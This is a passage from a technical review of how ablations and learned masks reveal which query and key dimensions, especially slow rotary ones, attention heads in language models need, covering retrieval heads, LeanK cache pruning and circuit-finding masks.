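| None | 54.09 | 56.66 | 58.72 |
| 16 fastest | 54.95 | 56.86 | 61.31 |
| 32 fastest | 53.39 | 56.90 | 56.53 |
| 16 slowest | 27.70 | 46.15 | 19.91 |
| 32 slowest | 15.18 | 36.57 | 0.58 |

Removing the fastest quarter of the dimensions from these heads lowered the score by at most 2.2 points, while removing the slowest quarter lowered it by at least 20. The fast dimensions still had some effect. Without the 32 fastest, Qwen's accuracy fell from 57.14 to 51.22 when the answer was in the 10th document, but it changed much less at the other two positions.

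Chiang and Yogatama also conclude that the slow dimensions matter less over short distances. The Llama results strongly support this. Removing the 16 slowest dimensions lowered accuracy from 60.49 to 13.82 when the answer was in the first document, but raised it from 48.59 to 51.98 when the answer was in the last one, right before the question. OLMo shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Qwen doesn't show it, as its accuracy was about 20 wherever the answer was.

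The experiment had no controls that removed random dimensions from the retrieval heads or slow dimensions from other heads. It therefore cannot rule out that removing any dimensions would impair the retrieval heads, or that slow dimensions are important to every head.

### Adding controls

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) added both controls. It used a needle-in-a-haystack task, in which the model had to repeat exactly a passphrase of five random characters hidden in text from old books. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight at the answer position fell on the passphrase in more than about a tenth of the samples.

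Deleting whole heads confirmed that this selection of retrieval heads worked. OLMo 2 7B's recall fell from perfect to zero without its 87 retrieval heads, but stayed perfect without 87 other heads chosen at random. Qwen2.5 7B's recall fell to 0.58 without its 58 retrieval heads and was unaffected by the random deletion.

Bayram then sorted dimensions by their actual rotation frequency and zeroed 16 of the 128 dimensions in each of OLMo's 30 strongest retrieval heads at once. The test used 200 texts of 4,096 tokens each.

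| What Bayram zeroed | Recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| 16 slowest dimensions | 0.885 |
| 16 fastest dimensions | 1.00 |
| 16 random dimensions | 1.00 |
| 16 slowest dimensions, in other heads of the same layers | 1.00 |

Removing dimensions chosen by row norm left recall at 0.985 or higher. On 23 texts, the model succeeded without the fast dimensions but failed without the slow ones, and the reverse never happened. If the two deletions were equally harmful, a split this uneven would occur about once in four million experiments. Two repetitions with new random seeds, which change the samples, gave recall of 0.86 and 0.91.

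Bayram presents the frequency ordering as a correction to Chiang and Yogatama, claiming that they used the storage order, but they state in a footnote that they did not. The disagreement matters less than it might seem because the storage order would have split pairs but still compared slow dimensions with fast ones.

Zeroing more dimensions made the difference much larger:

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Recall without the slowest | Recall without random ones |
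|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

A random control of 64 dimensions includes, on average, half of the 32 slowest, which may be why recall drops so far in the last row. Bayram ran this series with one seed and did not report a matching series for the fast dimensions.

Bayram zeroed the 16 slowest dimensions in 30 heads of Qwen2.5 7B. Average recall over three seeds was 0.31, compared with 0.92 after zeroing the same dimensions in other heads. In a single run with texts of 8,192 tokens, recall was 0.22.

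Bayram also measured perplexity on ordinary text to see whether the damage was limited to retrieval. Perplexity rose by 0.9% in OLMo and about 10% in Qwen, so the slow dimensions in Qwen's retrieval heads also help predict general text. Even the OLMo figure is hard to interpret, because perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which can be predicted without finding a distant fact.

Bayram attributes the results to slow dimensions encoding long-range position. The experiment doesn't test this, because the passphrase was always halfway through the text. With OLMo 2's base of 500,000, the 32 slowest dimensions barely rotate over that distance, so the results fit equally well with the head using them to match content regardless of its position.

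Both studies set dimensions to zero instead of replacing them with a mean. They show that the heads fail without the slow dimensions, but not whether the heads depend on variation in those dimensions or only on a constant contribution from them.

### Why smaller ablations found nothing

Bayram first zeroed 16 dimensions in one retrieval head at a time. Recall stayed at 1.00 for all 30 heads, whichever dimensions were zeroed.

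The model solved the task perfectly and with some margin. An exact-match score changes only when a wrong character becomes more likely than the right one, so the score stays the same if the right character has a large lead and the ablation removes a small part of it. Dozens of other retrieval heads were also still working. The probability of the correct passphrase would have been a more sensitive measure, but Bayram reports exact matches.

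Ablating 30 heads together got round this in OLMo and Qwen2.5 7B, but not in models with more redundancy. Bayram's frequency effect is recall without the slowest dimensions minus recall without equally many of the fastest. It depended heavily on the share of retrieval heads included:

| Model | About 30% of heads | 50–62% of heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.045 | −0.585 | −0.975 |
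| Mistral 7B | −0.005 | −0.225 | −0.69 |

Removing the slow dimensions from only 30 heads made it seem that Mistral did not need them. This was a false null, because the remaining heads could still copy the passphrase. Removing the dimensions from all 97 heads showed that Mistral did need them.

At 50% head coverage, the effect was negative in all five models tested, including Gemma 2 9B, and ranged from −0.125 in OLMo to −0.72 in Qwen2.5 7B. Bayram wisely claims only that the direction is the same in every model, since a separate run on Qwen2.5 7B at the same coverage gave −0.925 rather than −0.72.

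### The Mistral control and other limits

The evidence is weakest for Mistral. At 50% coverage, zeroing slow dimensions in its retrieval heads reduced recall by only 0.14 more than zeroing fast ones. Zeroing slow dimensions in the same number of control heads, which were supposed to be unrelated to retrieval, reduced recall to 0.00. By these numbers, the control heads mattered far more than the retrieval heads.

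Bayram attributes the result to the detector picking the wrong heads. A stricter detector measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the passphrase while the model produces the answer. With heads chosen that way, the frequency effect became −1.00 and recall in the control stayed at 1.00. In the rerun with the original detector, recall in the control was 0.585 instead of 0.00.

This explanation is plausible because a poor detector would leave real retrieval heads in the control group. But Bayram adopted the stricter detector for this test after seeing the control fail, and ran it with one seed on only two of the five models. In the second of these models, Qwen2.5 7B, the two detectors agreed on only about a quarter of the heads, yet ablating either set eliminated all or nearly all recall. So the conclusion about slow dimensions still held, but it's much less certain which heads do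 the retrieving.

There are other reasons for caution. Bayram worked alone, and no one else has reproduced the results. All the ablations used models with weights rounded to 8 bits. Bayram also checked OLMo at 16 bits and found nearly the same retrieval heads, but did not repeat the frequency ablations. Only the 16-dimension ablations in OLMo and Qwen2.5 7B used three seeds. The results also come from one artificial task, although Chiang and Yogatama's results with real questions agree with them for three of the model families.

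### When removal changes nothing

Mistral's false null came from redundancy between heads. The same thing can happen between dimensions of one head. Suppose two query dimensions each add 5 to the score of the right token, and the only other token scores 0:

| Dimensions removed | Score of the right token | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.99995 |
| Either one | 5 | 0.993 |
| Both | 0 | 0.50 |

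If two dimensions carry the same information, testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both deprives the head of that information. Michel and colleagues called heads that could be removed individually with little effect "redundant given the rest of the model", which is a weaker claim than calling them unused. When they removed many heads together, they could delete about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped noticeably, far fewer than the one-at-a-time results suggested.

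Fisher scores have the same limitation. RAP's estimate adds up the separate effects of each deletion and ignores interactions, so it can't predict that a second deletion will reduce performance more than the first.

Some backups are nearly inactive until the component they back up is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) built an artificial test with 100 such backups. Their average activity was about 0.04 in the intact system and 0.42 after the removal. Scores computed on the intact system identified them no better than chance, but scores computed after the removal did find them. Because the backups were planted, the test demonstrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is in language models.

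Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that ablation can understate a component's importance even when the other components don't adapt to the removal. The proof uses a simplified model that adds its components' contributions into a score and decides by the score's sign. For example, if two components each contribute −2 on one text and +2 on another, and a constant adds +1, the score on the first text is −3. Zeroing one component changes the score to −1, which leaves the decision the same. Substituting that component's value from the second text changes the score to +1, which flips the decision. Zeroing measures how large a contribution is, while substituting measures how much it differs between texts. Khemais shows that the size of either measurement doesn't limit the size of the other.

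These problems affect the finding that fast dimensions are dispensable more than the finding that slow ones are needed. Chiang and Yogatama masked 16 or 32 fast dimensions in every retrieval head at once, so duplicates within that group could not have hidden their importance. But the other 96 or more dimensions in each head could have compensated for the loss, and so could heads below the 0.5 threshold. The masking also left fast dimensions unmasked in all other heads, which handle most of the attention to nearby words. The evidence supports removing the fastest dimensions from retrieval heads for this kind of question answering, but gives little indication of whether they can be removed elsewhere.

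## How does a learned mask find the dimensions a head needs?

A head with 128 query dimensions has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible subsets, too many to ablate one by one. Deleting single dimensions takes fewer tests but doesn't reveal dimensions that can replace each other. A learned mask gives every dimension a multiplier, and gradient descent, which also trains the model's weights, adjusts all the multipliers together. It minimises the sum of two penalties, one for changing a chosen output and one for leaving dimensions switched on.

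### A mask for each head

Chiang and Yogatama learn a separate mask $u$ for every head, with one entry between 0 and 1 for each query dimension. The mask minimises

$$\big\|\text{Attn}(q, K, V) - \text{Attn}(q \odot u,\, K, V)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda \|u\|_1$$

Here $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of the tokens the head can attend to, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Chiang and Yogatama call the entries of the trained mask utility scores.

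The first term is the squared distance between the head's original output and its output with the masked query. It doesn't penalise changes in the attention weights that leave the output the same, such as when attention moves from one token to another with the same value vector.

The second term is the L1 penalty. Chiang and Yogatama set $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of dimensions, so in a 128-dimensional head the penalty equals the average mask entry. Keeping one dimension fully on adds 1/128, or about 0.0078, to the loss. Switching it off lowers the loss whenever the squared error rises by less than that.

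Consider again the head in which two query dimensions each add 5 to the score of the right token, while the only other token scores 0. Suppose the right token's value vector has length 1 and the other's is all zeros. With a penalty of 0.0078 per dimension, the costs are:

| Dimensions kept | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| One | 0.00004 | 0.0078 | 0.0079 |
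| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The mask keeps one of the two dimensions because it accounts for the effect of removing both, which single deletions miss. Which one it keeps is arbitrary. Partial values lower the total loss a little further, and the best masks have values that add up to about 0.7 across the two dimensions. A value of 0.7 on one dimension gives the same loss as 0.35 on each, so both dimensions can score low even though the head needs at least one of them.

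Chiang and Yogatama do not say whether they multiply the query before or after RoPE. The scores would mean different things in the two cases, because RoPE mixes the two dimensions in each pair it rotates.

### The scores and how well they held up

To train the masks, Chiang and Yogatama first had each model answer the questions about 20 documents. They then ran the model on the instruction, documents, question and its own answer, and fitted the masks to that text. Computing the utility scores took about 45 minutes per setup on one GPU, whereas testing every query dimension separately would take decades.

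In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the scores averaged over all heads and layers rise from the fastest dimensions to the slowest. Heads that attend more to the documents tend to have higher scores in their 16 slowest dimensions. In Llama and OLMo, but not Qwen, these heads also tend to have lower scores in their 16 fastest dimensions.

Chiang and Yogatama checked the scores by removing every dimension that scored below 0.5, in all heads at once, and asking the same questions again. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the removal, by the position of the document with the answer:

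| Position of the answer | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st document | 60.49 → 58.98 | 59.32 → 59.51 | 60.41 → 60.49 |
| 10th document | 53.18 → 52.66 | 53.45 → 53.52 | 57.14 → 55.25 |
| 20th document | 48.59 → 50.81 | 57.21 → 59.62 | 58.61 → 56.35 |
| Average | 54.09 → 54.15 | 56.66 → 57.55 | 58.72 → 57.36 |

No average fell by more than 1.4 points, even though the training had fitted each head's mask separately and small errors in hundreds of heads could have added up. However, Chiang and Yogatama don't report how many dimensions they removed, and they didn't compare the result with removing equally many at random. If only a few dimensions scored below 0.5, removing any other few might have had just as little effect. Chiang and Yogatama also tested the masks on the questions used to train them, so the results don't show whether the same dimensions are dispensable on other texts.

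A high score is harder to interpret than a low one because, as Chiang and Yogatama warn, a dimension may change the head's output without helping the model answer. They suggest this may explain the exception in Qwen, whose accuracy rose when they removed the 16 fastest dimensions from its retrieval heads.

### Protecting the model's final state

One remedy is to measure the error at the end of the model. *LeanK* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mask over keys, which is used to shrink the KV cache. The mask has one multiplier for each dimension of each key head, or 32,768 for Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them start at 1.

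A training text consists of a long context and a short answer. The context tokens attend to each other as usual, with all dimensions. When a token $i$ in the answer attends to a token $j$ in the middle of the text, LeanK scales each dimension's product by its multiplier $a[c]$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{c=1}^{d} a[c]\; q_i[c]\, k_j[c]$$

The first 128 tokens and the most recent 1,024 keep their ordinary scores. Many heads give the first few tokens a large share of their attention whatever those tokens are, and nearby tokens matter for most predictions. Zhang and colleagues consider both groups more critical than the middle. Masking them could harm predictions and would save little memory, because their keys take up a fixed amount however long the text becomes.

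The first stage of training minimises

$$\|H_{\text{full}} - H_{\text{scaled}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

where $H$ contains the last layer's vectors for the answer tokens, first with ordinary attention and then with the scaled scores. All heads train together, so LeanK can discard a dimension that strongly affects its own head if later layers ignore the change or another head supplies the same information. Chiang and Yogatama's objective would keep that dimension, because it compares each head only with itself.

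The first stage produces continuous multipliers, but a dimension takes up the same memory whether its multiplier is 0.3 or 1. The second stage therefore trains a mask of zeros and ones. It ranks all the dimensions in the model together and keeps a fixed share, for example the top 30%. It then rounds the number kept in each head to a multiple of 16 or 32, which suits the way graphics processors load data. A head with 37 selected dimensions would keep the 32 that rank highest. Because the share is fixed, this stage has no L1 penalty and minimises only the difference in the final vectors.

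Both stages were necessary. Training a binary mask from the start often failed to converge, and cutting off the first stage's ranking at 70% lowered Qwen's score by about 7 points on 64,000-token texts compared with the full procedure.

Zhang and colleagues trained on two artificial retrieval tasks with random keys and values, where a "key" is a label in the text, not an attention key. In the first task, the model is given a list of labelled values and must return the value for one label. They chose this task because it is hard and so protects the model's ability to retrieve information. In the second, each label has several values scattered through distracting text, and the model must list all the values for one label. This requires longer answers, which could help preserve the model's ability to generate longer text. The first stage took 2,000 steps and the second took 200.

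### LeanK's results

Zhang and colleagues tested the masks on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-context tasks such as finding hidden facts, tracking variables and answering questions. With 70% of key dimensions removed, the scores barely changed on average:

| Text length in tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | With LeanK | Qwen2.5 7B | With LeanK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| 8,000 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 89.8 |
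| 16,000 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| 32,000 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| 64,000 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| 128,000 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| Average | 87.1 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 84.2 |

Scores on some tasks changed more than the averages did. Qwen's score for tracking variables fell from 95.3 to 81.1 at 64,000 tokens and from 81.2 to 60.9 at 128,000 tokens. Its average rose at 128,000 tokens only because its score on one fact-finding task rose from 66.0 to 96.5. Without that task, the average would have fallen by almost 2 points. Llama's drop at 16,000 tokens came almost entirely from a task that involved picking out the most common words.

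Several RULER tasks resemble the training tasks, so other benchmarks are a better test of whether the masks generalise. On LongBench, which includes summarisation and code, Llama's score fell from 52.4 to 52.2 and Qwen's from 51.7 to 50.1. GSM-Infinite tests mathematical reasoning in long texts, and a model's score is the area under its curve of accuracy against problem length. Llama's score rose from 0.56 to 0.65, but Qwen's fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues present these results as strong generalisation, which fits Llama better than Qwen.

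The choice of training task made little difference in the one comparison LeanK reports. A Qwen mask trained on a retrieval task from another compression method scored 90.2 on RULER at 16,000 tokens, against 90.6 for a mask trained on LeanK's own tasks and 90.8 without a mask. Both masks were trained on tasks that involve retrieval, so the comparison doesn't show which dimensions a mask trained on, say, summaries would keep.

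LeanK's results show that a model can look up distant information with few key dimensions, but they give little evidence about how many it needs for nearby words or for reading the prompt. They also don't show that the models use only 30% of their key dimensions. LeanK prunes the keys only after the model has read the prompt, so every prompt token has already gone through all the layers with complete keys, and the pruning affects only the tokens generated afterwards. LeanK also leaves the first and recent tokens unmasked. At 4,000 tokens, these make up 28% of the text, so LeanK removes only about half of all key entries. At 64,000 tokens, they make up less than 2%.

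LeanK removes every key dimension in about 18% of Llama's key-value heads and 16% of Qwen's. Zeroed keys would still give the middle tokens a score of 0 and therefore some attention, so LeanK leaves these tokens out of the softmax and deletes their values too. These heads can still attend to the first and recent tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that they rely mainly on local context.

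### Queries, keys or values

Whether to mask queries or keys matters when heads share keys. Llama 3.1 8B has four query heads for each key head, so masks on queries can show that only one of the four needs a given dimension. A mask on keys has to keep that dimension for the whole group, but unlike a mask on queries, it can shrink the cache.

LeanK ranks dimensions individually. It doesn't have to keep rotary pairs whole, because it computes each key in full and prunes it only after the token has left the recent window, so it can apply the rotation before pruning.

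Values would need no search at all under Chiang and Yogatama's objective. Multiplying value dimension $c$ by $u[c]$ changes only entry $c$ of the head's averaged value vector $r$, and the squared error is

$$\sum_c (1 - u[c])^2\, r[c]^2$$

Each term in the error involves only one dimension, so one could find the best mask from the average size of each entry. A learned mask becomes useful for values when the error is measured after later layers have combined the entries.

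In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) put masks on queries, keys and values together. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Most of the models had 16-dimensional heads and no position embedding, so there were no rotary pairs to keep together. The sparse weights also make single dimensions more meaningful than in an ordinary model, because mixing two dimensions of a head would usually make many of the zero weights nonzero.

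The aim was to find the smallest circuit, the set of parts that suffices for one simple task. Besides attention dimensions, the masks covered feed-forward neurons and the entries that each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. The three methods differ in most of their choices:

| | Utility score | LeanK | Circuit mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention vectors masked | Queries | Keys | Queries, keys and values |
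| Final multipliers | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| What the mask preserves | Each head's output | The last layer's vectors for the answer | The correct next token |
| Value of a removed dimension | 0 | 0 | Its average |
| Texts | Questions about 20 documents | Two retrieval tasks | One simple coding task |

### Masks that isolate one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they minimised the prediction loss plus a penalty for every part kept. Each part has a learned number between −1 and 1, and a step function keeps the part if the number is positive and removes it otherwise. Gradient descent can't learn from a step function's slope, which is zero almost everywhere, so training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. After training, a search adjusts the number of parts until the loss reaches a target,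 usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

At every target, this method found much smaller circuits than ranking parts by gradient-based estimates of their effect. In one task, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. A single head does this with one query-key dimension and one value dimension:

1. The key dimension is active on an opening quotation mark of either type.
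2. The value dimension is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. The final token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type forward.

The query hardly varies in this head, so the choice of replacement value matters. Fixing the query dimension at a constant raised the loss on general code by 0.000026 per token, while setting the dimension to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The head depends on the dimension having a nonzero value, but barely on that value varying. Gao and colleagues say in hindsight that the query and key masks should have been tied, so that matching dimensions would be kept or removed together. With separate masks, a circuit can keep a key dimension while freezing the matching query dimension at its average.

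Other tasks needed more dimensions. A model used four query-key dimensions and three value dimensions across two heads to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. These small counts apply only to the task being measured, and the same head may use its other dimensions for other tasks.

A mask can also find a circuit that works differently from the original model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on small models trained on simple stories, reports a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" after a name. In the original model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key dimensions, so its head attends equally to every token. It still gets the right answer because it keeps only value dimensions that are large on names and close to zero elsewhere. Someone counting the dimensions in this mask would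 conclude that the head doesn't need queries or keys.

The replication also used a nonsense version of the task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Masking alone produced a circuit of about 30 parts that got over 95% of these right. On the real task, a similar loss took about 10 parts. In another test, 100 masks were trained from different random starts on sentences containing one male and one female name. Of the 77 that reached the target loss, many gave the right answer almost no probability when both names had the same gender, although the original model gave it 0.81 on average.

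These experiments mostly set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which according to the replication may have given more faithful circuits. But the underlying problem is that many different computations can produce the same correct token. The other two objectives allow fewer alternatives, because Chiang and Yogatama's masks have to reproduce every head's whole output vector, and LeanK's have to reproduce the model's last vector for each answer token, including the parts irrelevant to the answer.

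### Fixed masks and masks that follow the input

All three methods use the same mask for every text in their training data. If a head needs dimension 5 for half of the texts and dimension 9 for the other half, a fixed mask has to keep both.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the important key dimensions are much the same across tasks and text lengths. They computed each dimension's share of a head's attention scores on five RULER tasks and at several text lengths, and found correlations close to 1. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but the correlation covers every dimension in the model at once, so large, permanent differences between dimensions would keep it high even if a few dimensions mattered only for certain texts. Qwen also needed two masks, one for texts up to 32,000 tokens and one for longer texts, for which it uses a modified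 version of RoPE.

Some compression methods choose dimensions separately for each text, using the size of queries and keys instead of a learned mask. According to *Dual-QK* (2026), one of them, ThinK, selects key dimensions from the prompt and keeps that selection while the model writes its answer. Dual-QK itself selects dimensions for each new query, based on the query's largest entries. Because the next query may need different dimensions, it has to keep all the key dimensions in memory, so it reduces how much data the model reads but not how much it stores. ThinK did far worse than LeanK in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but mostly because it gives every head the same number of dimensions, so the comparison doesn't show that fixed masks are better.

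In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) learn masks that change with the input. They split each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. A piece that writes only to a single query dimension is a special case. They learn the directions along with the masks, so the pieces don't have to line up with the dimensions in which the weights are stored.

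A small neural network for each piece, the causal importance function, looks at how active the piece is on the current input $x$ and predicts a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number

$$m = g(x) + \big(1 - g(x)\big)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

A piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on. With an importance of 0.6, its multiplier can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and with an importance of 0 it can be anything from 0 to 1. Training makes the randomly masked model match the original model's output, while a penalty pushes the importances towards 0. A piece can therefore get a low importance only if the output stays close to the original under many combinations of full and partial removal.

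Random masking can detect dimensions that cancel each other. Suppose one query dimension adds 5 to a token's attention score and another subtracts 5. An ordinary mask can set both to zero without changing the head's output, so both get the lowest possible importance score. Random masking will often weaken one more than the other and change the output, so both get a high importance score. Both results are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone compressing the model can safely delete the two dimensions together, while someone trying to understand it would want to know that both are active and opposed.

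One of the researchers behind this approach, commenting on the replication of Gao and colleagues' work, explains that such cancellation also lets a mask get almost any result from a large model while keeping only a few of its parts. If the mask removes the right combination of important parts, the resulting errors cancel, and the remaining parts seem to do the task alone. Removing random subsets makes it much harder for a circuit to depend on one particular combination.

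Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method only on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. In language models, the importance function needs more information than a piece's own activity. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that a function using only this activity can be forced to give two occurrences of "bank" the same importance, even if only the second affects the output. The paper proposes a small attention network that also uses the other tokens to predict importance.

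*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds masks chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible, and a piece counts as unimportant only if the output holds up under them. The search for these masks has to be restricted, because otherwise it could exploit random noise and make even a correct decomposition fail. In the version described in the comment, the search must therefore use one pattern for a whole batch of texts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that the method finds algorithms in attention layers even when several heads implement them together. The model it decomposed has 67 million parameters, about a hundred times fewer than the models masked by Chiang and Yogatama and in the LeanK work.

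## What does the sparsity penalty do to the scores?

Without a penalty, training would not lower the scores of unused dimensions. Multiplying every dimension by 1 reproduces the original output exactly, so a mask that starts there has zero error and gradient descent doesn't change it. If the mask starts elsewhere, dimensions that have no effect on the output keep their initial scores. With the penalty, a score falls below 1 only when lowering it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error, so every score depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the dimension.

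### A formula for the scores

A simplified case shows how the two combine. Number the dimensions $i = 1, \dots, d$. Suppose that switching off dimension $i$ adds $c_i$ to the squared error, that scaling it to $u_i$ adds $c_i(1-u_i)^2$, and that the errors from different dimensions add up. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \Big[ c_i (1-u_i)^2 + \lambda u_i \Big]$$

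The slope for dimension $i$ is $-2c_i(1-u_i) + \lambda$, which is zero at $u_i = 1 - \lambda/(2c_i)$. Scores can't be negative, so the best score is

$$u_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2c_i}\right)$$

This formula would be exact for a mask on value dimensions under Chiang and Yogatama's objective, because the error then has one squared term per dimension. It is only an approximation for their masks on query dimensions, because the softmax makes the true error neither quadratic nor a sum of separate terms.

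With Chiang and Yogatama's penalty weight of 1/128, or about 0.0078, the formula gives these scores:

| Cost of switching the dimension off | Score | Score if the head's output were twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.0078 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.51 |

A dimension scores 0.5 when the effect of switching it off equals the penalty weight $\lambda$, so a cutoff at 0.5 removes the dimensions with effects smaller than $\lambda$. Dimensions with effects of $\lambda/2$ or less score exactly 0. Dimensions with large effects all score close to 1. For example, a dimension with an effect of 10 scores 0.9996, barely more than one with an effect of 0.1. An average score over many dimensions therefore mainly indicates how many have effects larger than $\lambda$, and much less how large those effects are.

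### Comparing heads

Doubling a head's output quadruples every squared error, which has the same effect on the scores as dividing the penalty weight by four. The score of the dimension in the last row of the table rises from 0 to 0.51, so the dimension would pass a cutoff of 0.5, although it contributes the same share of the output as before. Chiang and Yogatama apply one penalty weight to all heads and do not divide the error by the size of the head's output, so dimensions with equal scores in different heads may not be equally important.

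The size of the output is also partly arbitrary. The formula compares averaged value vectors before they are multiplied by the output matrix, so doubling the value weights and halving the output matrix would raise the utility scores without changing the model's predictions.

This problem doesn't undermine the finding that scores rise from fast to slow dimensions. A larger output scales the effect of every dimension in a head by the same factor, so it can't reverse the order of two dimensions in that head. Comparisons between heads are less reliable. Retrieval heads might score higher in their slow dimensions partly because they have larger outputs, but that would raise the scores of their fast dimensions too. In Llama and OLMo, the fast dimensions of retrieval heads tend to score lower, so output size alone can't explain the higher scores in their slow dimensions. In Qwen, the fast dimensions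 don't tend to score lower, so output size could be the explanation.

One remedy is to divide each head's error by the average squared length of its output. With $\lambda$ at 1/128, a dimension would then score above 0.5 if removing it changed the output by more than about 9% of its length. But a head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream would count as much as one that adds a great deal.

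LeanK avoids this choice because it measures a single error at the model's last layer. The penalty on every multiplier is weighed against that same error, and shifting scale between the value weights and the output matrix has no effect. The balance between penalty and error still depends on the size of the last layer's vectors, which can differ between models. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.06 for both Llama and Qwen, so a multiplier of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in the two models.

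### When a low score hides a necessary dimension

The softmax can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and only one dimension matters, adding 10 to the right token's attention score. The other token's attention score is 0. As in the earlier example, the right token's value vector has length 1 and the other's is all zeros. Switching the dimension off gives a squared error of 0.25, so the formula predicts a score of 0.98 for that dimension.

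However, at half strength the dimension still adds 5, and the right token still gets 99.3% of the attention. The squared error is about 0.00004, while the formula gives 0.06. Because scaling the dimension down adds so little error, the score that minimises the real loss is only about 0.39. A cutoff at 0.5 would delete the one dimension the head uses, and the right token's attention weight would fall from 0.99995 to 0.5.

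A head may therefore still need a weaker version of a dimension that gets a low score. Chiang and Yogatama's removal test somewhat reduces the risk of mistaking such dimensions for unused ones, because accuracy would have fallen if they had deleted many dimensions that the answers depended on.

Zhang and colleagues tried keeping the top 30% of LeanK's first-stage multipliers for Qwen2.5 7B and deleting the rest. Without the second stage, the model lost 10 points on RULER texts of 64,000 tokens, compared with less than 3 for the full procedure. They explain that the model can tolerate scaling some dimensions but not removing them, as in the two-token example.

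The comparison covers only one model at one text length. It suggests that the multipliers contain useful information about which dimensions matter, but are a poor guide to exactly which ones can be removed.

The first stage matters too, since binary masks trained without it often failed to converge, although Zhang and colleagues give no figures for this. This may be because an untrained ranking is arbitrary. The first mask would delete 70% of the dimensions roughly at random, and the damaged model's gradients would contain little useful information about which ones to restore.

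### Duplicate dimensions

When two query dimensions contribute the same amount to every attention score, the error and the L1 penalty both depend only on the sum of their multipliers. In the earlier example of two dimensions that each add 5, the best sum was about 0.7. Training can split that sum between the two multipliers in different ways, so which dimensions a cutoff deletes can depend on the split.

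If both multipliers start at 1, they have identical slopes throughout training and end at 0.35 each. A cutoff at 0.5 then deletes both, and the head can no longer distinguish the tokens. From a random start, they might end at 0.6 and 0.1, and the same cutoff would keep one. The two masks have the same loss, so the training objective doesn't favour the safer one.

Real dimensions are rarely exact duplicates, but near-duplicates cause a related problem. If one dimension adds 5.1 and the other adds 5, the head can get the same effect with a slightly smaller penalty by using the stronger one. The best mask therefore gives the stronger dimension about 0.7 and the weaker one 0, the lowest possible score, even though their strengths differ by only 2%. On another sample of texts, the weaker dimension might be slightly stronger, and the two scores would swap.

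### Charging for each open gate

The L1 penalty causes the shrinkage because it grows with the size of each multiplier. An $L_0$ penalty instead adds a fixed amount for every nonzero multiplier. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, point out that this penalty does not shrink the values that remain, whereas L1 produces zeros by shrinking everything.

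In the simplified case, a dimension then scores 1 if switching it off raises the loss by more than $\lambda$, and 0 if it raises the loss by less. A cutoff at 0.5 on the $L_1$ scores would select the same dimensions. The results differ in the two-token example, where the $L_0$ penalty keeps the necessary dimension fully on because turning it down to 0.39 would not reduce the penalty.

The difficulty is that a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Louizos and colleagues get round this with random gates. Each gate has a learned number $b$. At every training step, one draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and computes

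$$s = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log r - \log(1-r) + b}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

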